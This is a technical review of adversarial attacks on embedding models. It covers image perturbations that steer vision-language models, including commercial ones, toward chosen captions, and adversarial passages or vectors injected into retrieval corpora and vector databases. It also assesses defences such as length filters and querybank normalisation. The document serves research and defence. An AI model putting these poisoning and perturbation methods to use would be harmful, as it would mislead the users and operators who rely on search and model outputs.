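The bare word "elephant" is a very poor approximation to the centre of all captions about elephants. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of captions at 50 but reduced each one to its keyword, so that the attack aimed at the same word 50 times. About 1% of its searches succeeded, compared with about 55% for the full captions. Identical targets have no variance, so the failure must come from bias. The keyword alone also did worse than a single random caption did in the other tests, presumably because a caption is closer to the queries in length and style.

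The same change made little difference to classification, where success rose from about 42% with the class name alone to about 48% with full descriptions. Zhang and colleagues lowered the budget to 2 levels for that test because the attack would otherwise have succeeded nearly every time.

A realistic attacker will often have to take captions from somewhere else. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) also aim at the mean of normalised query embeddings, and they make the same distinction between attackers who have a sample of real queries and those who have only a substitute. The revised PTA paper used substitutes from other datasets, with Flickr30k captions to target MS-COCO queries and descriptions based on Caltech-256 to target ImageNet classes.

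| Task | Source of the descriptions | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | same dataset | 14.1 | 55.8 |
| Search | different dataset | 4.4 | 43.6 |
| Classification | same dataset | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| Classification | different dataset | 87.5 | 99.7 |

In search, the substitute captions lowered both attacks' success rates by 10 to 12 points, which was two-thirds of the single-target attack's success rate but only about a fifth of the set-target attack's. Averaging the Flickr30k captions removes their individual peculiarities but not a shift they all share, whereas a single substitute caption has both.

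Averaging over a set can also fail when the set is badly skewed. When Zhang and colleagues contaminated the pool of candidate captions with clustered ones, an attack aimed at a random sample from the pool succeeded only 2.4% of the time, less often than an attack aimed at a single random caption in the earlier tests. Choosing captions that covered the pool evenly raised the rate to 41.3%. Random samples still reached 42.0% when the pool contained near-duplicates and 31.6% when it contained outliers, and careful selection added 4 to 6 points. The choice of examples therefore matters for a set target too, but the examples need to represent the whole range of queries, and no single one has to be central.

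In the most extreme mismatch, the attacker had only text and images, but the users searched with sounds, such as a dog barking. Replacing the single target with the set target raised the success rate from 4.6% to 39.8% on LanguageBind, but only from 9.1% to 9.3% on ImageBind. LanguageBind's training ties sounds directly to text, while ImageBind connects the two only through images. A centre computed from captions may therefore lie close to the matching sounds in LanguageBind but far from them in ImageBind.

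## Vision-language models: several reference images instead of one

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. An image encoder, often from the CLIP family, turns the picture into embeddings, which a language model turns into text. A targeted attack might alter a photograph of a monkey to try to make the model describe it as a baseball player about to throw a pitch. The attacker writes the target description, so its wording is known, unlike in text search. But the attacker must still represent it in the surrogate's embedding space, using the embedding of the text itself, of one picture that fits it, or of several.

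In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue for using several reference images because a single image shows only one appearance of the target, which makes the attack sensitive to that image and less likely to transfer. Their attack generates a pool of images from the target description, keeps the five whose embeddings are closest to the description's, and uses all five as targets.

### Five references, one target vector

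Let v be the embedding of the altered image, r₁, …, r₅ the embeddings of the references, and w₁, …, w₅ their weights, which add up to 1. All embeddings have length 1. The loss for the group is

1 − Σ wₖ cos(v, rₖ) = 1 − v·m, with m = Σ wₖ rₖ,

so, as with any average cosine similarity, aiming at the group is the same as aiming at its weighted mean. The attack also uses the description's own embedding t, through the loss 1 − v·t. Wang and colleagues give the two losses equal weight, and their sum is

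2 − v·(t + m).

The text and the five pictures therefore also act as a single target vector, t + m. The target is t for a text-only attack and r₁ for an attack with one picture.

The weights are meant to favour the most relevant pictures. Each wₖ is proportional to exp(sₖ/τ), where sₖ is the cosine similarity between reference k and the description, and τ is 5. With similarities of 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30, the weights range from 20.1% to 19.9%, so m is nearly a plain average unless the program rescales the similarities first.

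### Most of the gain comes from using a picture

Wang and colleagues paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with captions from MS-COCO. They altered each photograph by at most 8 levels over 100 steps, then asked the attacked model what the image showed. GPT-4 judged whether the answer matched the target caption. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched for three open models from 2023.

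| Attacked model | Text only | One image only | Text and five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2 | 72.1 | 83.2 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| LLaVA | 27.6 | 61.0 | 66.1 |

The ablation compares the first column with the last, which makes the group look more effective than it is, because most of the gain between them comes from using a single generated picture without any text. That picture alone gains 33.4 of the 38.5 points on LLaVA, 12.2 of 12.7 on BLIP-2, and 23.9 of 35.0 on UniDiffuser.

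That leaves gains of 11.1 points on UniDiffuser, 5.1 on LLaVA and 0.5 on BLIP-2. With 1,000 images, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 2 points, so the BLIP-2 result is indistinguishable from no gain, while the UniDiffuser gain is clearly real. Even the real gains can't be attributed only to using several reference images, because the third column adds the text as well as four more images to the second, and all five images come from the top of a ranked pool.

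The group does better on a second measure, the similarity between the model's answer and the target caption, which Wang and colleagues averaged over five text encoders. On BLIP-2 this score was 0.751 for the text, 0.758 for one image and 0.784 for the text with five images. The gain from one image to the text with five images was the larger of the two, although the success rate hardly changed. Perhaps the answers matched more of the caption's details, but not enough for many more of them to pass GPT-4's test.

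The single-image baseline, MF-ii, did far worse than a text target in the multimodal experiments, but it did better than the text target on all six open vision-language models that Wang and colleagues attacked. A search engine compares an image's embedding directly with a text's, but the language model inside LLaVA was trained on the embeddings of real photographs. If an image is made to match a caption's embedding, its own embedding is probably in a region where few photographs' embeddings are.

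### How much of this is transfer?

The surrogate for UniDiffuser appears to have been CLIP ViT-B/32, which UniDiffuser also uses as its image encoder. For BLIP-2 and LLaVA, the attack's layer settings also correspond to the size of the attacked model's own encoder. If the encoders were the same, the attacker already had the part of the model that turns images into embeddings and lacked only the part that turns embeddings into words.

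The group's gain would then be closer to target generalisation than to transfer between encoders. Averaging five pictures weakens details the caption doesn't mention, such as a scoreboard behind the baseball player. This would help even if the surrogate and attacked encoders were identical.

A test of transfer would compare one reference with five on models whose encoders differ from the surrogate. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent retest, and it used other surrogates. But the generated references were not available, so it used the target image as the only reference and couldn't make that comparison.

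### From one reference to five, and beyond

Wang and colleagues varied the number of reference images in attacks on UniDiffuser. The similarity score was 0.6970 for the baseline and 0.7418 with one reference. It was highest with five references and declined slightly with more.

The baseline's score matches MF-ii's to all four decimals, so the baseline seems to have been an attack with one generated reference image and no text. If so, the first and larger part of the rise was between two attacks that each used one image, and it must come from adding the text, choosing the best image in the pool, or other parts of the attack that may have been switched on.

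Five references is the default, so the score with five should equal one of the scores in the ablation, either 0.7545 with only the text and the group or 0.7705 with every part of the attack. Going from one reference to five therefore added between 0.013 and 0.029. Going from the baseline to one reference added 0.045, so the group accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths of the total rise.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline after five to less relevant references. This is a consequence of ranking. When examples are independent random draws, adding more never makes the expected error of their mean worse. In a ranked pool, each new picture fits the description less well than the one before. Suppose the peculiarities of each picture add an error with a variance of 1, and each step down the ranking shifts the picture another 0.15 units away from the intended meaning, always in the same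 direction. The expected squared error of the mean is then

1/K + (0.075 (K − 1))²

for K references. It is 1.00 for one reference, 0.29 for five and 0.56 for ten. A larger pool would move the best size upwards, because the tenth-best of 1,000 pictures fits better than the tenth-best of 20.

Ranking pictures by closeness to the text also works against the group's stated purpose of covering different appearances of the target, because the five pictures nearest to one text embedding are likely to be more alike than five random ones.

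### Intermediate layers matter more

The full attack has two more parts, both of which use features from the encoder's intermediate layers. The first compares the altered image with the references at three of these layers. At each layer, the target is again a weighted average of the references' features, computed once for the token that summarises the whole image and once for the mean of its patch tokens. The second part compares the altered image's intermediate features with those of the target text and uses no reference images.

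The next table gives the targeted success rate in percent for each combination that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Parts added to the text target | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| Group | 83.2 | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| Image features at intermediate layers | 84.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Text features at intermediate layers | 78.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| Group and image features | 88.8 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
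| Group and text features | 83.7 | 85.1 | 65.3 |
| All three | 89.4 | 94.7 | 96.4 |

Matching image features at intermediate layers raised attack success on LLaVA by 65 points, while using the group of reference images raised it by 38.5. When intermediate-layer matching was already in use, adding the group at the final layer raised success by only 3 to 4 points on each model.

The comparison with intermediate text features is more informative. Without any images, these features matched the group of reference images on BLIP-2 and came within 5 points of it on the other two models. So a text-only attack that uses only final-layer features is weak, and improving on it doesn't require any reference images.

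These figures may still understate the effect of using five references instead of one. The intermediate image targets are also averages over the five references, and no row of the ablation uses a single reference at those layers. If the peculiarities of one picture matter more in the middle of the network than at the end, averaging could help there in a way the ablation doesn't measure.

### One target image as a set of parts

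Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, used a single target image. Their FOA-Attack matches the altered image to the target on both the embedding of the whole image and local features, the vectors that the encoder produces for individual patches. Before this matching, a clustering algorithm reduces the local features of each image to a few cluster centres, initially three.

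The attack then compares the two groups of centres by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance, where the distance between two centres is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Unlike an average over all pairs, this does not reduce to a comparison of means. Suppose, using plain distances on a line, that the target has centres at 0 and 10. An altered image with both centres at 5 has the right mean, but each centre is 5 units from its partner. An image with centres at 10 and 0 has a total distance of zero, because the order doesn't matter. The algorithm smooths the pairing to make it easier to compute. With very heavy smoothing, every centre in one group would be paired equally with every centre in the other, and the loss would again depend only on the two means.

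FOA-Attack and the other attacks in this section also changed the answers of some commercial systems. Newer versions have replaced most of the models tested, so the comparisons within each experiment are more useful than the success rates.

On 100 images, removing the local matching lowered FOA-Attack's success rate from 81% to 76% on one model and from 16% to 12% on another. But the full attack runs again with five clusters if it fails with three, and an image counts as a success if either attempt works. Jia and colleagues report that the first attempt alone succeeds on 76% and 12% of images, the same rates as without local matching. The version without local matching probably had only one attempt, since it has no clusters to increase. If so, the entire gain could come from the second attempt.

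The test of more clusters has the same problem. Further attempts with eight and then ten clusters raised success to 84% and 18%, but extra attempts can never lower the success rate, so the rise doesn't show that more clusters help. To measure the effect of the number of clusters, Jia and colleagues would have had to compare single attempts with three, five, eight and ten clusters.

### Auxiliary target images

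Zhao and colleagues start from M-Attack, which compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of one target photograph at each step. Over hundreds of steps, the target crops amount to a set, and on average the attack aims at their mean embedding, though each step uses only one of them. Zhao and colleagues object that a severe crop may cut out the main object and leave only background, so the target embedding jumps from step to step.

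Their successor, M-Attack-V2, crops the target only slightly and adds auxiliary images. These are photographs from MS-COCO whose embeddings are closest to the target's, so they are real pictures, whereas SGHA-Attack generates its references. The default is two auxiliary images, and the loss is

L(v, y₀) + (0.3/2) [L(v, y₁) + L(v, y₂)],

where y₀ is the embedding of the target image, y₁ and y₂ are those of the auxiliary images, and L falls as cosine similarity rises. This again means aiming at one vector, y₀ + 0.15y₁ + 0.15y₂. The original target has 77% of the weight. If each auxiliary image has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target and 0.7 to the other, adding them turns the aim by only about 6 degrees. Equal weights would turn it by 19.

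Zhao and colleagues support this with a theorem that gives upper limits on how far a severe crop can move the target's embedding and how far a slight alteration can move an auxiliary image's embedding. But comparing the two limits doesn't show which embedding actually moves less. The theorem also can't explain why several images should work better than one, since the embedding of a single uncropped target doesn't move at all.

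In an ablation on a version of the attack that used one crop of the altered image per step, removing the auxiliary images lowered success from 44% to 32% on one commercial model and from 57% to 49% on another. Part of the drop may come from a change in cropping, because Zhao and colleagues treat the auxiliary images as a replacement for severe crops and may have restored those crops when they removed the images.

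The differences are also small for a test with 100 image pairs. The complete attack scored 58% on the first model in the ablation but 76% on the same model in the main comparison, apparently with the same settings. This gap is larger than the difference the auxiliary images made.

Varying the number of auxiliary images from one to five had little effect. In a test on two models that varied both this number and the momentum strength, success stayed between 58% and 71%. Raising the total weight of the auxiliary images from 0.3 to 1 changed success by at most 10 percentage points on the same models. If covering more of the target class were important, five images should have worked noticeably better than one, unless their low weight gave them too little influence.

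Zhao and colleagues also noticed that successful attacks tended to have neat target pictures with a central subject. They base this on typical examples, but it suggests a simpler alternative to using several references, which is to choose one carefully. None of these experiments compares using a group of pictures with using only the most central picture in it, as the caption experiments did for search.

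### A comparison on the same surrogates

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack-V2 and a newer attack, PRAFAttack, on six recent open models, using the same three surrogate encoders and 300 steps for each attack. PRAFAttack uses one target image but matches it at intermediate layers as well as the final one. Shahgir and colleagues also started each attack from the output of SPARK, a generator they trained to produce a useful first version of the altered image. The figures are average success rates in percent on 1,000 image pairs.

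| Attack | Target images | Random start | SPARK start |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 3 | 50.5 | 65.8 |
| PRAFAttack | 1 | 61.6 | 69.0 |

From a random start, the attack with one target image scored 11 points higher and used about a twenty-fourth of the computation. This fits the SGHA-Attack ablation, in which intermediate layers also mattered more than extra references. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images, because the two attacks differ in several other ways, and M-Attack-V2 ran without two of the four encoders that Zhao and colleagues had selected for it.

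With the better starting point, the gap shrank to 3 points, although neither attack's target had changed. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from how far each attack got in 300 steps. This is less clear because Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with PRAFAttack's loss, so its output already has some of the benefit of matching intermediate layers. Even so, changing only the starting point improved M-Attack-V2 by 15 points, more than the auxiliary images added in either of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons.

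## Search queries too varied for one centre

The captions in the earlier search experiments all described one concept. An attacker who wants an item to appear in nearly every search must target queries on unrelated topics, such as mortgages, basketball and plant diseases. As with the handbag seller, the attacker's item is in the collection that users search, and their queries form the target set. The item is an altered image in some of these studies and a new text passage in others. A new passage has no perturbation budget because there is no original to stay close to.

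### One topic or ten

Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and pairs of queries on the same topic have an average cosine similarity of 0.64. This average is the squared length of the topic's mean query embedding, so an item whose embedding points in the same direction as the mean has a similarity of 0.8 to a typical query. If the best genuine result for each query has a similarity of 0.7, that item comes first in a typical search on the topic.

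Now suppose users ask about ten such topics equally often, and queries on different topics have a similarity of zero. The average similarity over all pairs drops to 0.064, so an item at the overall centre has a similarity of only 0.25 to each query and is outranked in every search.

| Items | Position | Similarity to the nearest queries | Searches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre of all ten topics | 0.25 | 0% |
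| 1 | centre of one topic | 0.80 | 10% |
| 5 | midway between the topics in each of five pairs | 0.57 | 0% |
| 5 | centres of five topics | 0.80 | 50% |
| 10 | centres of all ten topics | 0.80 | 100% |

The overall centre still has the highest possible average similarity to the whole set. An item at one topic's centre has an average similarity of only 0.08, but it wins a tenth of the searches. Average similarity is therefore a poor guide to how many searches an item will win when the queries are varied. The crane example had a similar problem with just two clusters.

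### One item per cluster

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) divided a large set of training questions into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups embeddings around k centres. They optimised one adversarial passage for each cluster, maximising its average inner product with the cluster's questions.

They then added the items to 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and tested them on questions the attack had not used, from the Natural Questions collection. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) later reran the experiment in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. Each cell gives the percentage of questions with at least one of the attacker's items in the top 20 results, first in the original and then in the rerun.

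| Embedding model | 1 item | 10 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |
| DPR, several datasets | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| DPR, one dataset | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |

A single item almost never worked on the last three models, as expected from the example when a set is scattered. With 500 items, Zhong and colleagues reached at least half of the questions on every model. The large disagreement over Contriever-ms may come from a misprint in the original, as Li and colleagues suspect.

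The rerun also tested a version that aimed at the mean of each batch of questions instead of the individual questions. This cut the time per item from four hours to 15 minutes, with similar success overall. The average inner product with the questions in a batch equals the inner product with their mean, so the two objectives are identical for the same batch, and any differences in success must come from chance or the implementation.

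In these experiments the number of items grew with the number of clusters, so they don't show how much clustering helps by itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, make a more direct comparison. They inserted vectors directly into the database, with no need for texts that produce them, and kept the number at about 1% of the collection. The vectors appeared in about 30% of top-ten results when they were all near the overall centre, and in about 80% when they were spread over the cluster centres.

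They also found almost no genuine vectors near the centre of the whole database or the centres of individual clusters. This helps the attacker, because an item at the centre is closer to most queries than an unrelated document is, though a relevant document may be closer still.

### Longer embeddings

With Contriever, a single item reached more than 80% of very different questions, which doesn't fit the example. This is probably because Contriever compares embeddings by inner product without setting their length to 1, so an item can score higher just by having a longer embedding. In the ten-topic example, tripling the length of the embedding at the overall centre raises its score from 0.25 to 0.76, enough to win every search.

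Zhong and colleagues found that their items had unusually long embeddings. When they capped the length of every passage's embedding at 1.75, the success rate of 50 items fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%.

Length may also explain how well the items worked on unfamiliar questions. The same 50 items reached between 69.6% and 100% of queries in eight other collections, on subjects from finance to medicine. When Zhong and colleagues inserted just the item for each query's nearest cluster, success fell only to 94.2% on Natural Questions, but from 76.1% to 28.6% on a collection of scientific papers. Many of the earlier successes on the scientific papers had therefore come from items aimed at other topics.

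### From one query to all of them

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested nine embedding models with target sets of varying breadth. They used MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and 8.8 million passages. With the narrowest target, one known query, a single item always reached the top ten.

The next target was a concept, such as "iPhone" or "mortgage". The attack used half of the concept's queries and was tested on the other half. For the broadest target, it used 25,000 queries on all subjects and was tested on about 7,000 others. The objective was always similarity to the queries' centroid, with one centroid per cluster when there were several items.

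The table gives the percentage of test queries with at least one item in the top ten. The last column shows results from a simulation in which the items' embeddings point in exactly the same direction as the cluster centres.

| Model | Comparison | One concept, 1 item | One concept, 10 items | All subjects, 100 items | All subjects, 100 exact centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | inner product | 99.9 | 100 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
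| Contriever-MS | inner product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| ANCE | inner product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| mMPNet | inner product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

On every model, ten items for one concept did better than a hundred for all subjects. Even one concept was usually too varied for a single centre, since going from one item to ten at least doubled the success rate on five of the nine models.

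The last column shows two reasons for failure. On MiniLM and aMPNet, even exact centres reached only about 1% of queries, so a better attack on the same hundred targets would have gained almost nothing. On Arctic, exact centres reached 81.1% and the actual items only 18.6%, so the targets were good but the items did not get close enough to them.

Attacks on a concept also succeeded for queries less similar to the attacker's sample. For the 30% of test queries least similar to that sample, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for "iPhone" and from 72% to 59% for "mortgage".

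Ben-Tov and Sharif also proved that finding the best division of the queries is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In their tests, k-means was usually the best practical choice. With few items, a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the candidate covering the most queries did slightly better on some models. The ten-topic example suggests why. With five items, ignoring half of the topics works better than pairing them up, but k-means rates both options equally because it measures average closeness and doesn't count searches won.

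### How a model spreads its embeddings

The same queries can be close together in one model and scattered in another. Some models place all texts in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity, a property called anisotropy. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that attacks tended to succeed more often on more anisotropic models.

It isn't obvious why this should help, because anisotropy raises the scores of genuine results too. Suppose every embedding combines a direction shared by all texts with a part specific to its content, and two unrelated texts have a similarity of a. An item that points in the shared direction has a similarity of √a to every query. A genuine passage scores a + (1 − a)r, where r is the similarity of its specific part to the query's. The item therefore wins if

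r < √a / (1 + √a).

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query test, unrelated messages had an average similarity to the queries of 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM. With these values for a, the item beats passages with r up to 0.45 on E5 but only up to about 0.11 on MiniLM. Real embeddings are less regular, but this shows how a narrow cone can favour the centre. One centre still isn't enough for all subjects, because in a collection of millions most queries have several closer matches.

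The evidence linking anisotropy to vulnerability comes from only a few models, and Arctic fits the pattern poorly. Unrelated texts had a similarity of only 0.17 under Arctic, yet it was the most vulnerable of the five models that use cosine similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether anisotropy causes the vulnerability.

They also conclude that models using inner products are more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. The table supports this only because of the two Contriever models. With one item per concept, the other two inner-product models average 27%, compared with 26% for the five cosine models.

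### One image for thousands of captions

A single centre worked much better when the queries were captions and the collection contained images. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang and colleagues aimed one altered image at the mean of 100 random MS-COCO captions, with a budget of 16 levels. In tests with the ImageBind encoder, that image was the top result for an average of 85.1% of all 25,000 captions, while the most frequently retrieved genuine image came first for only 102. Using more than 100 captions to compute the mean added little.

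These captions are spread out, with an average similarity of 0.22 between two random ones. The centre should therefore have a similarity of about 0.47 to a typical caption, and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. The altered image reached 0.392, which was still higher than the 0.311 that genuine images averaged with their own captions. Whether one centre is enough therefore depends on the competing images as well as on the spread of the queries. There were also few competing images, since the collection held 5,000, compared with 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO.

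When the queries and the collection were both bird photographs, the altered image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries. It ranked in the top ten for 87.7%, but that collection had just 200 images.

The type of centre mattered little, as long as it was an average. The geometric median gave 85.3% and the centroid 85.1%, while the most central real caption gave 11.8%. In the earlier caption experiments, too, even a carefully chosen single caption was a poor substitute for the mean.

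Zhang and colleagues also aimed images at narrower sets of captions, either all those containing a given word or one of 1,000 clusters. The table shows how often the altered image was the top result for its target MS-COCO captions. In the last three rows, the attacker computed the centre from another dataset's captions.

| Source of the attacker's captions | All captions | One word | One cluster |
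|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 85.1 | 28.6 | 100 |
| MSR-VTT (videos) | 35.8 | 67.1 | 91.1 |
| AudioCaps (sounds) | 10.6 | 58.9 | 96.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8 | 18.2 | 71.6 |

Clusters were the easiest target in every row. Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, whereas clustering groups similar captions. The 100% result is weak evidence of success on unseen queries, because the attack appears to have aimed at the same captions that the test used. The last three rows are a better test of unseen queries, although the clustering there used the MS-COCO captions as well as the substitutes.

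The 28.6% is puzzling because an image aimed at the captions containing a word should suit those captions at least as well as an image aimed at everything, as it did in the other three rows. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the exception.

Narrow targets also kept the altered images out of other searches. Images aimed at a word ranked first for 0.2% of all captions, while images aimed at a cluster ranked first for 8.6%.

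### Transfer between models

Covering many queries did not make the items work on other models. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models and no successes between different families. Ben-Tov and Sharif found some transfer within families, such as between the two Contriever models, but little elsewhere. Transfer was weakest for the broadest target set.

Zhang and colleagues computed altered images using three encoders and tested them on a fourth. The images ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on OpenCLIP-ViT, but for only 0.2% on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on OpenCLIP-RN50. However, ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT share the core of their image-processing network, and each was used to compute the images tested on the other.

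The attack still had some effect on those two models. The altered image's median rank was 597 on AudioCLIP and 764 on OpenCLIP-RN50, while a random image would rank around 2,500. The image had moved towards the captions' centre in each new model, but not far enough to reach the top of the search results.

### Defences against broad and narrow targets

Limits on embedding length work well against items that depend on length. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that removes passages with unusually long embeddings on Contriever-MS, against items aimed at one concept. Without the filter, the attack reached almost 100% of queries. With it, the attack reached 9.6%, even after they adapted it to keep its embeddings shorter. Such a filter does not protect models that use cosine similarity.

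Filters that detect unnatural text are less dependable. A language model separated Zhong and colleagues' passages from genuine ones almost perfectly, but adapted versions of Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack kept most of their success on E5. Keyword search, which doesn't use embeddings, returned none of Zhong and colleagues' passages.

Another defence, querybank normalisation, penalises items that are close to too many queries. It keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that ranks highly for them, by an amount that depends on the item's similarity to the bank. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it reduced how often an image aimed at all captions was the top result from 85.1% to 0%, and slightly improved ordinary searches. For images aimed at a cluster, the rate fell only from 100% to 95.3%, because few queries in the bank concerned the targeted topic. With a faster version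 of the defence, the image aimed at all captions reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% with the full version.

Li, Zhou and colleagues studied attacks that insert vectors directly into a database. They found that methods for reducing this kind of popularity either made ordinary searches much less accurate or gave little protection. Their detection filter stopped some versions of the attack and missed others.

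*When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) applies the popularity test when an item enters the database. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that no check at that stage can reliably stop a coordinated group of items, because their embeddings have the same geometry as those of a legitimate batch of documents on one topic. A check that rejected the group would also reject too many genuine documents.

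## Class codes in adversarial training and robustness testing

Defenders measure a model's robustness by attacking it and checking how accurate it remains, so an attack with a poorly chosen target makes the model look more robust than it is. The choice of target also matters in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, because the model can learn only from the attacks used in training.

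ATRDH, the first adversarial training method for hashing, comes from the same 2021 paper as the attack THA. On FLICKR-25K, a 32-bit model trained with ATRDH has a search score (MAP) of 73.3% for ordinary queries. In a 2023 study of robustness testing, Wang and colleagues attacked this model with several methods. ProS-GAN left the score at 73.3%, DHTA lowered it to 53.3%, and their own attack, PgA, lowered it to 33.8%. Testing only with ProS-GAN would have made the model seem safe.

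### Untargeted attacks need a code too

PgA is untargeted, so it only has to spoil the search, but it still needs a code to move away from. Moving away from a code h is the same as moving towards its opposite, −h, because any code that differs from h in d of the K positions differs from −h in the other K − d. Untargeted attacks therefore face much the same choice of target as targeted ones:

- HAG moves away from the code of the original image, a single exemplar.
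- SDHA moves away from the images that share a label with the original, a set.
- PgA moves away from a "pharos code", which is close to the images that share a label with the original and far from those that don't.

The pharos code resembles ProS-GAN's trained prototype, but a formula gives it directly.

### Deriving the code

The objective is the same as ProS-GAN's, with weights added, and the relevant images are now those that share a label with the input. Let pᵢ be the hash codes of the relevant images, nⱼ those of the irrelevant ones, and uᵢ and wⱼ their weights. The aim is to find the code b that minimises

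Σ uᵢ d(b, pᵢ) − Σ wⱼ d(b, nⱼ).

Substituting d(b, h) = (K − b·h)/2 turns this into

constant − ½ Σₖ bₖmₖ, with mₖ = Σ uᵢpᵢₖ − Σ wⱼnⱼₖ,

where k runs over the positions of the code. Each bit contributes separately, so the best choice is bₖ = sign(mₖ).

Three papers that share an author use this formula. Wang, Lin and Li (2022) call the result a centre code in *CgAT*. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, which introduced the defence SAAT, calls it a mainstay code. SAAT divides each sum by the number of images in it, so that the larger group doesn't outweigh the smaller one just because of its size. PgA sums over all pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant image, which has the same effect.

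If all the weights within each group are equal, the code has +1 wherever +1 is more common among relevant images than among irrelevant ones. In the earlier example, 60% of cats and 90% of other photographs had +1 at some position. The average bits are therefore 0.2 and 0.8, so m is −0.6 and the formula gives −1. Without the second sum, the formula is the majority vote.

SAAT and PgA also give less weight to relevant images that share only some labels with the input. If the input is labelled "cat", a photograph labelled "cat", "sofa" and "person" gets a weight of 0.58 in SAAT and 0.5 in PgA, while an irrelevant photograph gets 1. As a result, distance from other classes has more influence on the code.

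Unlike a trained prototype, the formula gives each image a fixed weight, so it may set a bit to move the code further from images that are already far away. It is optimal only for its own objective, but it has no network to train, so it avoids the failures that trained prototypes had on MS-COCO. In the SAAT paper's tests, which used 32-bit codes directly as search queries, the formula's code beat the majority vote by 5.4 points on FLICKR-25K, 3.1 on NUS-WIDE and 6.6 on MS-COCO. It beat the better of two trained prototypes by 1.1, 0.5 and 10.4 points on the same datasets.

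As with the trained prototype, some of the advantage over the vote may come from the extra data. The closest available check compares the formula's code with SDHA's, which uses only relevant images. When the search used the opposite of each code, as a perfect untargeted attack would, scores for the original class were 4.0, 2.1 and 0.5 points lower with the formula's code than with SDHA's. The irrelevant images therefore seem to help, though very little on MS-COCO.

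### How much stronger the attack becomes

Wang and colleagues also ran each attack for only 20 steps, all with the same optimiser. The table gives the search score for the original class after each attack, in percent, first on an undefended 32-bit model and then on one trained with ATRDH. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 / 73.3 | 76.7 / 65.9 | 57.9 / 50.9 |
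| DHTA | 34.2 / 55.2 | 26.9 / 58.3 | 19.5 / 32.8 |
| HAG | 25.0 / 52.4 | 15.4 / 48.9 | 15.2 / 27.7 |
| SDHA | 24.7 / 43.7 | 18.3 / 49.1 | 15.4 / 27.9 |
| PgA | 16.2 / 37.6 | 12.4 / 43.8 | 12.5 / 22.5 |

PgA beat the next-best attack by 3 to 9 points on undefended models and by 5 to 6 points on defended ones. It also concentrates on bits it has not yet flipped, but this explains little of its lead. In the 100-step version, removing this feature raised the score on the defended FLICKR-25K model only from 33.8% to 34.7%.

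SDHA's set was no better than HAG's single image in four of the six tests. This may be because SDHA's more complex objective takes more steps to optimize. With its usual number of steps, SDHA beat HAG by 5 points on the undefended FLICKR-25K model.

The risk of overestimating robustness by testing with a weak attack is clearest on CIFAR-10, where each image has one label. Every attack lowered the score of an undefended 32-bit model below 7%, so the choice of attack hardly mattered. The ATRDH model scored 62.7% on ordinary queries, 31.9% under an attack aimed at a single exemplar, and 13.5% under PgA. A random ordering of ten equally large classes would score about 10%, so PgA removed nearly all of the model's useful ability, while the single-exemplar attack made it seem to keep half its accuracy.

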